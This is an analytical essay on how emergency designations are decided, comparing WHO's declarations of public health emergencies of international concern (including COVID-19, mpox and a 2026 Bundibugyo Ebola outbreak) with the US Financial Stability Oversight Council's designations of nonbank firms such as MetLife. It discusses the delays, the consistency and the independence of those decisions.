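China first officially reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The Emergency Committee of 15 experts met by teleconference on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree. It met again on 30 January, reached a consensus, and Tedros declared a PHEIC the same day.

By the second meeting a week later, Jee reports, the disease had reached five of WHO's six regions, people outside China were infecting one another, and confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818. This evidence was much stronger, but several countries had already confirmed imported cases by 23 January. The committee seems to have been waiting for proof of international spread, though the regulations' definition required only a risk of it.

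Jee also writes that a declaration "requires a consensus of committee members". The regulations contain no such rule, though the members may have understood their task that way. Tedros could have decided for himself on 23 January, as he did in July 2022 when he declared an mpox emergency despite a split committee.

The lack of consensus accounted for one week of the 30-day delay. It is hard to say how much difference that week made, because many governments did little in the six weeks that followed. By 25 March, 198 countries had reported 436,518 cases, and most of those countries had had weeks of formal warning. A WHO emergency declaration places few duties on governments, so its effect depends on their willingness to respond.

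### Mpox, 2024

Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox. A new strain, clade Ib, began spreading in the Congolese province of South Kivu around September 2023. In late July 2024 cases began to appear in Burundi, Rwanda, Uganda and Kenya, none of which had reported mpox before. The African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, declared a continental emergency on 13 August. WHO's committee met the next day, and Tedros accepted its advice within hours.

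The decision came about 20 days after the first cases in those four countries, but about 11 months after the first signs of the new strain in the Congo. Counting from those first signs raises the median delay for all eight emergencies from 54 days to about 85.

The shorter figure is the better measure of WHO's speed if the event is the strain's spread across borders, the part of the definition that first became certain in July. But a PHEIC requires only a risk of such spread, and South Kivu borders Burundi and Rwanda. An evaluator who counts from the first foreign case credits WHO with a fast response to something it might have anticipated. The same problem will arise with any danger that builds up gradually, because a later starting date can make a slow decision look fast.

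### Bundibugyo Ebola, 2026

The beginning of the 2026 epidemic is the best documented of the four. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reconstructs it from public situation reports and official statements.

| Date | Event | Days since first known symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | A health worker in Rwampara, in the Congolese province of Ituri, falls ill | 0 |
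| 5 May | A social media post draws attention to unexplained deaths in Mongbwalu, also in Ituri | 11 |
| 8 May | Officials issue an alert at provincial level | 14 |
| 12–13 May | Field teams find severe fevers, deaths and sick health workers | 18–19 |
| 14 May | A laboratory in Kinshasa detects an ebolavirus in eight of 13 samples | 20 |
| 15 May | Sequencing identifies Bundibugyo virus; the Congo declares an outbreak and Uganda confirms an imported case | 21 |
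| 17 May | Tedros declares a PHEIC | 23 |
| 19 May | The Emergency Committee meets and agrees | 25 |
| 22 May | Tedros issues temporary recommendations | 28 |

Recognition took 21 of the 23 days before the declaration. The first 11 passed before any public sign of trouble, and another three before an official alert. Laboratory detection took six more. Tedros's unprecedented decision not to wait for the committee saved roughly two days, since the declaration would otherwise have come on about 19 May.

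The delay in recognizing the outbreak was partly technical. The first samples tested negative for the common Zaire species of Ebola virus and for seven other diseases, including malaria and cholera. GeneXpert, a compact testing machine, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, as WHO warned in its recommendations. A negative result for Zaire could easily have reassured people when it should have prompted a broader search. Four health workers in Mongbwalu died within four days, before any laboratory had confirmed the cause.

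The two-day figure may overstate how much faster WHO was than for COVID-19, because the COVID-19 count starts from a report of unexplained pneumonia, well before anyone had identified the virus. The closest equivalent in 2026 is the provincial alert of 8 May. The declaration came nine days after that alert, which is still less than a third of the COVID-19 delay.

The recognition delay, however, was probably longer than 21 days. Akem and Oben cite modelling from Imperial College London suggesting that 400 to 800 people in the Congo might have been infected by 17 May. The epidemic would have had to double every 2.7 days to grow from one case on 24 April to 400 by that date. Even confirmed cases, which rose quickly in late May partly because testing was expanding, doubled only about every 3.4 days. The health worker in Rwampara was therefore unlikely to have been the first patient, and WHO expected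 the numbers to keep rising because the virus had circulated undetected for so long.

Uganda nearly missed its first case as well. A Congolese man sought care in Kampala on 11 May and died on 14 May, and a laboratory found the virus only by later testing a stored sample. That result gave WHO its evidence of international spread on the same day the Congo confirmed its outbreak. Without the sample, WHO would have had weaker grounds for declaring an emergency on 17 May.

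### What the fast declaration achieved

The response fell behind the epidemic almost at once. Between 15 and 27 May the number of Congolese health zones with confirmed cases rose from three to 13. On 27 May the laboratory in Ituri received 73 samples but analysed only three that day. The province had no standard Ebola treatment centres when the outbreak began. On 21 May someone set fire to two treatment tents at Rwampara's hospital while six patients were receiving care.

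By 2 August the outbreak was already the second-largest Ebola epidemic in history, according to WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). When the committee met for the second time on 18 August, the Congo had 5,021 confirmed cases and 2,378 deaths, and Tedros told it that the outbreak was "far from being under control", Bernama reported. Aletihad (2026) reported Africa CDC's calculation that the Congo had recorded seven times as many cases in three months as West Africa had in the first three months of its epidemic. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee called the epidemic's growth and geographic expansion "of grave concern".

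By the third meeting, on 17 November, Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases, and the Congo's total had risen to 11,613. That implies about 71 new confirmed cases a day since mid-August, compared with about 54 a day in the first three months, so the epidemic was still growing but no longer multiplying as it had in the spring. Of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before the meeting, WHO counted 452 outside treatment centres, a sign that many patients never reached care. Tedros issued new recommendations on 25 November. By the day before, the Congo had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

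The WHO declared an emergency in two days, but acting quickly was clearly not enough to prevent a very large epidemic. The declaration could affect only what happened after 17 May, and hundreds of people had probably caught the virus by then. It may still have helped, since nobody knows how many people would have died without it.

The declaration did prompt some action. In *Day Zero* (2026), the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which promotes the goal of having vaccines, treatments and tests within 100 days of an emergency, treated 17 May as the first day of its countdown. The 100 days ended on 25 August. At about that time, researchers were preparing a trial of Ervebo, an existing Ebola vaccine, without knowing whether it protects people against this virus (WHO, 2026). Three months later the committee was still calling for faster trials.

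Observers disagree about the international response. Cullinan wrote in *DRC's Ebola Outbreak* (September 2026) that the world rode "fast to rescue" the Congo, but nobody could say for sure how many agencies were responding or how many people they employed. The epidemiologist Olayinka Stephen Ilesanmi argues in *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola* (allAfrica, 2026) that support came too late. In November, MSF's *Ebola in DRC* described persistent gaps between resources and action. These accounts are compatible if money and staff reached the country quickly but were slow to reach patients.

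War is a large part of the explanation. Between the declaration and mid-August, WHO (2026) recorded 12 attacks on health care, which kept response teams out of some areas and discouraged patients from seeking treatment. *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that by November WHO regarded armed conflict as one of the biggest obstacles to containment. A PHEIC gives the Director-General no means of ending the conflict.

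Faster recognition might have helped more than a faster decision, but it does not guarantee a small outbreak. Ugwu and colleagues compared four outbreaks of Ebola and the related Marburg virus and found that those detected earlier tended to be smaller. Rwanda detected Marburg after about 19 days in 2024 and had 66 cases, while the Congo detected an Ebola outbreak in Bulape after 25 days in 2025 and had 64. Detection in West Africa took about 85 days. The 2026 epidemic does not fit this pattern, because its official recognition delay of 21 days is close to those of the two small outbreaks. The virus had probably been spreading for much longer than the records show, and conditions in Ituri probably mattered more than the date of detection.

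Uganda is the most useful comparison because it received the same declaration on the same day. By 29 May it had nine confirmed cases, at least three of them health workers, and was following 436 contacts. It detected no new cases between 16 July and the committee's report in late August, and the committee commended its government for controlling transmission so quickly. Uganda had major advantages, because its outbreak began with a few travellers rather than hundreds of undetected infections, and its health teams did not have to work in a war zone. It could also act on the declaration early in its outbreak, whereas in Ituri the virus had already spread through several towns when the declaration came.

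## How consistent and independent WHO emergency decisions have been

WHO's Emergency Committees have also considered events that never became PHEICs. Comparing these events with declared PHEICs is the best available test of whether committees apply the PHEIC definition consistently. Two research teams have made this comparison using the statements WHO publishes after committee meetings.

### The reasons that committees gave

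*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) covers 66 committee statements about nine events, from the influenza pandemic of 2009 to the first weeks of COVID-19. Six of the nine became PHEICs. For each statement, the paper records which of the three conditions for a PHEIC the committee said or implied were met, along with other considerations, such as gaps in knowledge about the disease.

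Committees did not always require all three conditions. In February 2016, one committee recommended a PHEIC over Zika without mentioning any of them, although 25 countries in the Americas had reported cases. Later that year, another advised against a PHEIC over yellow fever, even though it found a risk to other states and wanted more international support. Committees also weighed the same consideration differently in different outbreaks.

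| Consideration | Counted towards a PHEIC | Counted for little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Little is known about the disease | H1N1 influenza, Zika | MERS, COVID-19 |
| The disease has crossed a border | Ebola in West Africa | Ebola in Kivu (June 2019) |
| The response needs international coordination | H1N1 influenza, polio, Ebola in West Africa | Ebola in Équateur, Congo (2018), because the existing response was good |
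| A mass gathering is approaching | Polio (the Hajj) | MERS (the Hajj), Zika (the Olympics) |

Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, extended the analysis to 101 statements from ten committees, the last from November 2023. One researcher coded every statement by hand, without predefined categories, and the team then agreed on the main themes. They found the same inconsistency, but also better explanations since COVID-19. Statements averaged 1,020 words before the pandemic and 2,992 afterwards. Committees began to describe their disagreements and to report regularly on members' conflicts of interest.

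Both studies have the same weakness, because a committee may discuss a question carefully and then publish only a short statement. They disagree about the first PHEIC, the 2009 influenza outbreak. Mullen and colleagues concluded that the committee considered the outbreak extraordinary, while Hemmat and colleagues found no explicit mention of this in its 217-word statement. Lawrence Gostin, one of Mullen's co-authors, had publicly criticised WHO's handling of Ebola in Kivu before the study appeared.

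A committee may have good reasons to treat two new viruses differently, but the committees seldom gave those reasons. Governments therefore could not have predicted from the statements how the next committee would decide.

### Ebola in Kivu, 2018 and 2019

The committee on the Kivu epidemic advised against a PHEIC in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, then recommended one in July 2019. On the day of the April decision, Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, pointed out that the Congo had 1,186 cases, more than the 1,070 West Africa had when WHO declared an emergency there. The comparison is inexact because the West African figure seems to include only confirmed cases, and the virus there had already reached several countries.

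The June refusal is harder to defend. The Congo had recorded 2,108 cases and 1,411 deaths, and Uganda had just detected its first cases. The committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and had spread internationally, but concluded that it did not meet all three conditions. The unmet condition must therefore have been a potential need for a coordinated international response, yet the committee also urged the international community to "step up funding and support" for the response.

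In the transcript of WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019), the acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said that a PHEIC had only two consequences. WHO could share information without the affected country's consent, and it could issue temporary recommendations. The committee saw no need for either, because the Congo and Uganda were already open about the outbreak and other countries were following WHO's advice. But a declaration might lead airlines to stop flying to the region and neighbours to close their borders, so Aavitsland saw "potentially a lot to lose".

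This is a sensible cost-loss argument, but the definition of a PHEIC does not include whether a declaration would help. David Fidler, an American scholar of international law, accused the committee of adding tests that are not in the law. Mullen and colleagues likewise argue that committees should judge only the technical evidence for the three conditions and leave the political consequences to others.

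The committee's concern about travel and trade has some legal basis, because the regulations require the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic. But that is a separate factor for the Director-General to weigh, and it does not show that an outbreak falls outside the definition. The regulations give the committee no way to find that an outbreak meets the definition while advising that an announcement would do harm, so a committee that believes both has to misrepresent one of those views.

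The committee also treated the possible harms and benefits of a declaration unequally. It took the risk of border closures into account, but when a journalist asked why it did not use a declaration to attract money, Aavitsland replied that this would be "a misuse of the instrument". Neither border closures nor donations were part of the definition of an emergency.

A month later, the committee changed its advice, mainly because Goma, a Congolese city of two million people with close links to other countries, had confirmed its first case. Members also said that the outbreak was receiving too little attention and that a PHEIC would bring it more. Hemmat and colleagues point out that attention is not one of the conditions either. The case in Goma made wider spread more likely, but the virus had crossed an international border before the June meeting.

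Speakers at the press conference also showed some confusion about the law. Aavitsland told journalists that states "have to follow" temporary recommendations, but these are not binding. Tedros said that the committee "has decided for a third time", although the decision was his own. Mullen and colleagues found that no committee had included an expert in global health law, and they recommend adding one, which would be an easy way to prevent such errors.

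### MERS and polio

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), caused by a coronavirus first identified in 2012, is the best-known event that never became a PHEIC. WHO's emergency committee on MERS first met in July 2013, about ten months after WHO learned of the virus, and had met ten times by September 2015. South Korea's 2015 outbreak, the largest outside the Middle East, had 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths. The committee warned of a significant risk of further outbreaks but never called MERS extraordinary.

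The MERS committee advised against declaring an emergency mainly because the virus did not spread in a sustained way from person to person and most outbreaks stayed within health-care settings. Both facts affect how far a disease is likely to spread, and no pandemic followed, so the advice looks sound in hindsight. It is more doubtful under the wording of the regulations, because MERS had already reached many countries. Later committees also did not always treat human-to-human transmission as decisive. The first COVID-19 meeting ended without a declaration, although the committee knew that people were infecting one another.

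The MERS committee gave governments regular expert advice for two years without WHO declaring a global emergency. Convening a committee can therefore serve as an informal warning, although WHO has never defined it as one.

Polio shows the opposite problem, an emergency that has lasted more than 12 years. Since the PHEIC began in 2014, the committee has argued that being so close to eradication is itself extraordinary and that ending the emergency might encourage complacency. In April 2025 it published the statement from its forty-first meeting, according to WHO's *Statements*.

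The committee may well be right that countries should keep up their control measures, but an emergency designation that has lasted 12 years no longer alerts health ministers to a change. For continuing risks, the regulations provide for standing recommendations, which WHO issued for COVID-19 after ending that emergency. The COVID-19 committee had earlier supported prolonging the PHEIC partly to "maintain global attention", the same argument that the Kivu committee had used to start one. That argument will always count against ending an emergency, because ending it risks losing attention.

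### Mpox, 2022

The 2022 mpox committee explained its reasoning better than earlier committees had. At its first meeting, in June, it noted that few patients were severely ill or in hospital, but that the virus was spreading in countries with no previous outbreaks. Hemmat and colleagues describe this discussion as the first to address all three conditions for a PHEIC clearly. Members' opinions differed, and the committee advised against declaring one.

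The committee met again in July and failed to reach a consensus. Tedros reported that nine members were against a declaration and six were in favour, and declared a PHEIC anyway. It was the first time a Director-General had gone against the majority of a committee. Reporting a headcount was also unusual, since Aavitsland had insisted in 2019 that Emergency Committees never vote and instead agree on a joint statement.

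The episode weakens the complaint that unelected specialists make the decision in practice. It also shows the value of publishing dissent. A joint statement would have hidden that six experts considered the situation an emergency, and outsiders would have been less able to judge whether Tedros was being reasonable.

No Director-General has so far refused to declare an emergency that a committee recommended, but Tedros has declared one without a committee's support and, in May 2026, another before a committee had met. This pattern makes missed events less likely but offers less protection against false alarms, because nobody can overrule a Director-General who declares too quickly.

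The meaning of the conditions also remained unsettled after clearer discussion. At the committee's third meeting, some members argued that the criteria were inadequate for an informed decision. When WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, the committee discussed falling case numbers but did not assess the three conditions again.

### Influenza in 2009 and the advisers' industry ties

The most serious challenge to the independence of WHO's experts came after the H1N1 influenza pandemic. Critics focused mainly on a decision made in June 2009, separate from the PHEIC declared on 25 April. In June, Margaret Chan, then Director-General, raised influenza to the highest level of an alert scale that WHO has since abandoned and called it a pandemic. Her announcement activated contracts under which some governments had agreed to buy vaccines.

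The pandemic proved milder than many experts had feared, and governments had large stocks of unused vaccine. In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, accused WHO and national authorities of exaggerating the danger and wasting public money. The medical journal *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that manufacturers of pandemic drugs had paid experts who helped write WHO's earlier guidance on those drugs. WHO had not disclosed those ties in the guidance.

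WHO also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret until the emergency ended in August 2010, saying it wanted to shield them from outside pressure. The list it then published showed that several members had declared links with industry. Secrecy may have reduced lobbying during the pandemic, but it prevented anyone outside WHO from checking for conflicts of interest while the committee's advice still mattered.

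In 2011, the official review, led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, found no evidence of wrongdoing and no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It criticised WHO for weak procedures on conflicts of interest and for describing pandemics inconsistently. The inconsistency had allowed critics to claim that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic to fit a mild disease.

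Those findings make deliberate exaggeration unlikely, but they do not fully rule out improper influence, because WHO itself had convened the review. Payments can also affect judgement without leaving evidence, so disclosure has to come before the decision.

The PHEIC itself was probably not a false alarm on the evidence then available. The virus was new, it had crossed borders and nobody yet knew how dangerous it was. Hemmat and colleagues point out that the committee acted despite acknowledged gaps in its information, before WHO had raised its alert to the level for transmission between people. Waiting for better evidence of severity would have taken weeks, and the virus would have kept spreading.

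WHO has since begun naming committee members publicly. Its page *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*, for example, lists the chair and vice-chair with their posts. Readers can now look for conflicts of interest during an emergency, but they still cannot see how individual members argued.

### Pressure from affected states

Affected governments, like industry, may put pressure on WHO. They have an interest in WHO refusing to declare an emergency if they can present the refusal as praise for their response. After the June 2019 refusal, the Congolese health minister, Oly Ilunga, described the decision as a testament to the country's response, which he called "effective" (Medical Xpress, 2019).

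That does not prove that the government influenced the committee. Congolese and Ugandan officials briefed the committee before it deliberated, as the regulations allow, but Aavitsland declined to say what concerns the officials had expressed about a declaration. WHO could settle such questions by publishing affected states' written submissions after each meeting.

More direct evidence comes from West Africa. The Associated Press later obtained internal WHO emails from 2014 in which officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected governments, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. The officials wrote these emails before the committee first met, which suggests that political concerns can delay a declaration by keeping the question from the experts. A study of committee statements would not detect this kind of delay.

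A state can also affect the outcome through the evidence it provides. According to Mullen and colleagues, WHO announced after the first day of the COVID-19 meeting in January 2020 that it had too little data from China to reach a decision. The next day, the committee was almost evenly divided. The experts depended on information from a government that had much to lose from their conclusion, whether that government was withholding information or lacked it.

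Fear of travel and trade bans affected the experts too. Nathalie MacDermott, an Ebola researcher at Imperial College London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO declaring the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic* that the Kivu outbreak had met the conditions for a PHEIC before July 2019. But she considered the committee's reluctance understandable because restrictions would have fallen on a very poor region. When WHO finally declared the emergency, Fletcher (2019) wrote in *Ebola Emergency Shadowed By Cross-Border Risks, Funding Gaps & Vaccine Challenges* that the declaration might bring more aid but also threatened the cross-border trade and travel that were normal in the area.

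### What a declaration changes

The case for declaring earlier depends on what declarations achieve, and there is little evidence about that. The effect on funding is the easiest to trace. In June 2019 WHO had received only $43.6 million of the $98 million it needed for the Kivu response from February to July. Preparations in the four neighbouring countries at greatest risk were another $27 million short, and WHO had scaled back some of that work.

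On 24 July, a week after the declaration, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response. The timing suggests that the PHEIC helped, but WHO was already estimating the cost of a much larger response plan in June, and Tedros said that month that donations had begun to increase. The case in Goma would have worried donors even without a declaration.

The 2026 Ebola emergency is a less encouraging example. Eleven days after the declaration, Joanne Liu, a former international president of MSF, called international aid insufficient in *Message of Independent Panel Member Dr. Joanne Liu on the Ebola Bundibugyo*. She belongs to The Independent Panel, a group of former leaders and health experts first appointed in 2020 to review the COVID-19 response. A month into the Ebola response, the panel warned that emergency money was still not reaching the front line fast enough.

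Help can also go to the wrong places after a declaration. Smallpox vaccines protect against mpox, but during the 2022 emergency they went mostly to the Americas and Europe, according to Els Torreele, an adviser to the panel quoted by Health Policy Watch. The declaration prompted rich countries to protect their own populations, and no vaccines reached the African regions where mpox was endemic, including the Congo, where the next mpox emergency would begin.

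Countries often restrict travel against WHO's advice. In 2014 Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the countries worst affected by Ebola. On 31 January 2020, a day after WHO had declared COVID-19 an emergency and advised against travel restrictions, the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China.

It is much less clear that the declarations caused these restrictions. The Australian and Canadian measures came more than two months after the PHEIC, when Ebola was already widely reported. In January 2020, governments could see Chinese case numbers rising daily. A committee that withholds a declaration to prevent border closures may therefore lose the benefits of an alarm and see borders close anyway. Mullen and colleagues recommend that WHO deal with unjustified restrictions separately, although it has few ways to punish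 states that impose them.

The effect on national preparations is the hardest to establish. Many governments acted on COVID-19 only around the time Tedros called it a pandemic, and some observers think his use of the word prompted them. But Italian hospitals were already overflowing, and nobody has separated the effect of WHO's language from that of the news.

### Would more levels of alert help?

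After the first COVID-19 meeting, the committee complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of its choice. Tedros supported adding an intermediate level, which the divided committee could have used to agree on a lesser warning on 23 January 2020. The committee on the Kivu outbreak considered it an emergency for the Congo and the region but not for the world, and had no formal way to say so.

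The official 2021 review of how the regulations worked during COVID-19 concluded that more alert levels would not have fixed slow national responses, because governments had been slow to react even to the highest alarm available. This argument is persuasive for COVID-19, where an intermediate alert would have come only a week before the actual alarm. It is weaker for Kivu, where the committee spent nine months choosing between a global alarm and none.

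A committee under pressure could settle on the intermediate level as a compromise and stay there too long, particularly if affected states lobbied for it. The level would be most useful if each step had its own criterion and consequences, such as an automatic release of funds, so that the committee would need a reason to choose it beyond the wish to compromise.

The 2024 amendments instead added a higher level of alert than the PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency. Hemmat and colleagues welcome the plainer name, but warn that the new level's test of wide geographical spread overlaps with the PHEIC's test of international spread and may create further inconsistency. They suggest reserving "extraordinary" for historic pandemics and using "unusual or unexpected" for an ordinary PHEIC. This change would require another amendment.

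Africa already has an intermediate level in practice, since Africa CDC can declare a continental emergency. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (2026) calls this power a pivotal development for the continent. WHO ended the second mpox emergency in September 2025 while Africa CDC kept its own in force, and SSHAP, a network of social scientists who advise on health crises, asked whose priorities determine what counts as a global concern. Both decisions may have been correct, because a disease can stop being a global emergency while it is still a continental one.

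### A declaration as a sign of earlier failure

In October 2026 the Independent Panel questioned how much attention emergency declarations receive. In its report on mpox, *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the panel argues that the virus had caused outbreaks in poor African communities for more than 50 years before neglect allowed it to become a global danger affecting 82 countries. At the report's launch, the panel's co-chair Helen Clark said that a declaration "means we're already acting too late for so many people" (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*).

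Torreele, who wrote the report, said that rising cases and a new variant spreading through sexual contact were clear warnings by 2023. The panel wants governments to invest in primary health care, in research led by affected countries and in local people who can detect and report outbreaks. Torreele still thinks it is important to announce when an outbreak is out of control, but considers it wasteful to wait until then.

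Uganda's experience in 2019 supports the case for preparation. Michael Ryan, who then ran WHO's emergencies programme, said modest funding had paid for border screening, treatment units and laboratories there before Ebola arrived. In April, Uganda ran a full-scale exercise in the area where the first cases appeared in June. The health service then isolated the patients and traced 98 contacts within days, a month before WHO declared the emergency.

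The argument is less useful for deciding which warnings deserve money. Mpox is an obvious candidate in hindsight, but many neglected diseases cause small outbreaks for decades without spreading around the world. A government that acted on every early sign would respond to many false alarms for each real danger. General investments such as clinics and laboratories partly avoid this problem because they are useful whichever disease spreads next.

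## Financial designations decided by a council of regulators

A WHO declaration obliges governments to do very little, so none has had much reason to fight one in court. A designation by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) puts a private company under years of stricter supervision, and the company has the right and the money to resist. The council has designated four companies since Congress created it in 2010. All four had left the list by October 2018, and the council has designated none since.

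### Who sits on the council

The Dodd-Frank Act set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) after the 2008 financial crisis, when trouble at companies outside ordinary bank supervision, such as the insurer AIG and the investment bank Lehman Brothers, spread through the financial system. The council has ten voting members. Nine head federal bodies: the Treasury (whose Secretary chairs the council), the Federal Reserve, and the agencies responsible for national banks, deposit insurance, credit unions, securities, derivatives, housing finance and consumer finance. The tenth is an independent insurance expert, whom the president appoints for six years. Two federal officials and three state regulators are nonvoting members.

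FSOC is therefore a council of officials, not independent scientists. Its members both weigh the evidence, with help from their agencies' staff, and vote, whereas at WHO outside specialists advise and the Director-General decides. FSOC's members can see confidential supervisory data that university economists can't obtain. But an election can replace most of these members even when the evidence about a company hasn't changed.

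Even the seat reserved for an insurance expert may be empty. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's 15 July meeting lists nine voting members or their delegates, but no insurance expert. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) does not list one among those present on 29 September either, although the council's new budget still pays for that member's office.

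### From screening to supervision

FSOC can designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States, or if the nature, size or interconnectedness of its activities could do so even when the company is healthy. At least two-thirds of the voting members then serving must agree, including the Treasury Secretary. With all ten seats filled, a designation needs seven votes, and the Secretary can block a designation that the other nine members support.

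Rosemary Collyer's ruling in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) describes the three stages of review that the council originally used. In the first, staff screened a broad group of companies and advanced those that had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. In the second, staff studied the remaining companies more closely, mostly using information that regulators already held. A company learned that it was under review only at the third stage, when it could submit its own evidence. The council has since merged the first two stages.

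A company facing a proposed designation can ask for a hearing, and after a final designation it can sue in a federal district court. The court may overturn the decision only if it was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that standard, a judge checks whether the council considered the relevant factors and explained its reasoning, but does not independently assess how dangerous the company is.

The Federal Reserve supervises designated companies. It must set stricter standards for their capital, liquidity and risk management and require a plan for winding each company up. The council reviews each designation every year and can remove it by the same two-thirds vote.

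The act also lets the council skip the usual notice and hearing in an emergency. The council has never used that power, so its record includes only slow decisions about companies that were not in immediate trouble.

### Four designations in six years

| Company | Designated | Removed | Who ended the designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 8 July 2013 | 29 September 2017 | The council |
| GE Capital | 8 July 2013 | 28 June 2016 | The council |
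| Prudential | 19 September 2013 | 17 October 2018 | The council |
| MetLife | 18 December 2014 | 30 March 2016 | A federal court |

The council told MetLife on 16 July 2013 that its review had reached the third stage, and designated the company 520 days later. In between, staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. The designation lasted 468 days, less time than the third stage had taken, before Collyer overturned it.

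This period cannot be divided into recognition delay and decision delay, as it can for an epidemic, because there was no date on which anyone confirmed a danger. The slow pace probably did little harm, since MetLife was sound throughout. The Federal Reserve was also slow. It had set no specific standards for MetLife by the time of the designation, and it had not completed special capital rules for designated insurers by the time the last of them left the list.

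It is also hard to say whether the council chose the right companies. AIG is the easiest case to defend, because the government had committed as much as $182 billion to rescuing it during the crisis. None of the four has collapsed since its designation ended, but this is weak evidence that the designations were false alarms, because the first legal ground for designation concerns what would happen if a company got into serious trouble, and none of them did.

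### The insurance expert's dissent

The council designated MetLife by nine votes to one. S. Roy Woodall, its insurance expert, voted against, as he had in the Prudential case. There he objected that the council had imagined policyholders rushing to withdraw their money, as in a bank run, while all the company's insurance subsidiaries failed at once. He found the MetLife scenarios implausible too, and thought his colleagues had misunderstood insurance products and state regulation.

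Insurers are less exposed to runs than banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?*, they offer far fewer products that customers can cash in on demand. The majority could answer that AIG was also a regulated insurance group, and that its trouble came largely from credit derivatives and securities lending, which are outside traditional insurance. A specialist's knowledge of how a business normally behaves is only part of what regulators need to know about a crisis.

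Woodall had been Kentucky's insurance commissioner and had led an industry association. His career gave him knowledge that the other voting members lacked, but also ties to the industry under review. Any expert body in a specialised industry will face this problem, because many of the people who understand the companies have worked for them. FSOC dealt with it reasonably well by giving Woodall one vote in ten and publishing his dissent. Outsiders could then compare the dissent with the majority's reasoning, though MetLife's lawyers could also use it.

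### The MetLife ruling

Collyer overturned the designation on two grounds. The first was that the council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. FSOC's 2012 guidance sorted the factors in the law into six categories and said that three of them (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation) would be used to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. With MetLife, the council assumed distress and analysed only the consequences. In its brief to the court, FSOC (2015) argued that it did not have to do a "threshold vulnerability analysis".

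The court's objection was narrow. An agency may change how it interprets a law if it explains why, but FSOC insisted that it had changed nothing. Collyer found that FSOC had also changed what it meant by a threat to financial stability without explaining why. Its guidance had defined such a threat as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". FSOC pointed to companies that would lose money if MetLife failed, but never estimated their losses or showed how those losses would cause damage on that scale.

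Collyer's second ground was that the council had ignored cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had ruled that an agency told to regulate power plants if "appropriate" must consider what the regulation would cost. Dodd-Frank tells FSOC to consider any other risk-related factors it deems "appropriate", and Collyer applied the same reasoning. The council had assumed that supervision would bring benefits, though the standards did not yet exist, and had deliberately left out the cost to MetLife. The law firm Dechert wrote in *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* that a council that ignores costs cannot know whether a designation does more harm than good. But the council could not have consulted *Michigan*, which the Supreme Court decided six months after MetLife's designation.

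FSOC had estimated the loss if MetLife got into trouble, which is only the *L* in the cost-loss rule (act if *p × L > C*). The ruling pushed it towards estimating *p* and *C* as well. This is sound in principle but hard for rare events. Suppose that a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, that it has a 0.5% chance of failing in any year, and that supervision would reduce this chance by a fifth. Supervision then averts an expected loss of $500 million a year, so it is worthwhile if it costs $300 million. But if the true chance of failure is 0.2%, the benefit falls to $200 million, which is less than the cost. No statistical record could reliably distinguish between these two probabilities for a single company.

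Jack Lew, then Treasury Secretary, objected strongly to the ruling, saying it left MetLife "subject to even less oversight than before the financial crisis". *FSOC Shouldn't Be Shocked a Judge Slammed SIFI Process*, an opinion article in American Banker, replied that Lew was defending the policy, whereas the council had lost because it neglected well-established administrative law. Both can be right, since a badly reasoned decision may still identify a dangerous company.

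The government appealed in 2016, and Dechert predicted that the members and staff responsible for the designation would leave long before the appeal ended. In January 2018, under a new administration, the council dropped the case, so no higher court settled the matter.

### Did the removals follow the evidence?

The evidence is strongest for GE Capital, which the Congressional Research Service reports sold $272 billion of assets between 2012 and 2016. The council released it under Barack Obama, who was also president when it was designated. This is how a designation ought to work, since the company reduced the danger it posed and was then released.

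AIG had shrunk too, from $1,048 billion in assets in 2007 to $498 billion in 2016. But most of that restructuring came before its designation, so it cannot by itself explain why the council changed its mind in 2017. The members voted six to three for removal. All three opponents were Obama appointees, but so was Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen, who voted for removal, so partisanship may explain only part of the split.

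Prudential's removal is the hardest to explain by changes at the company, because Prudential had grown since its designation. The council found no significant decrease in Prudential's market exposure, investments or market share, and no real improvement in how easily regulators could wind it up. It relied on Prudential's lower leverage, the largest banks' smaller exposures to the company, and changes in state regulation. These were real improvements, but it seems doubtful that the council of 2013 would have considered them enough.

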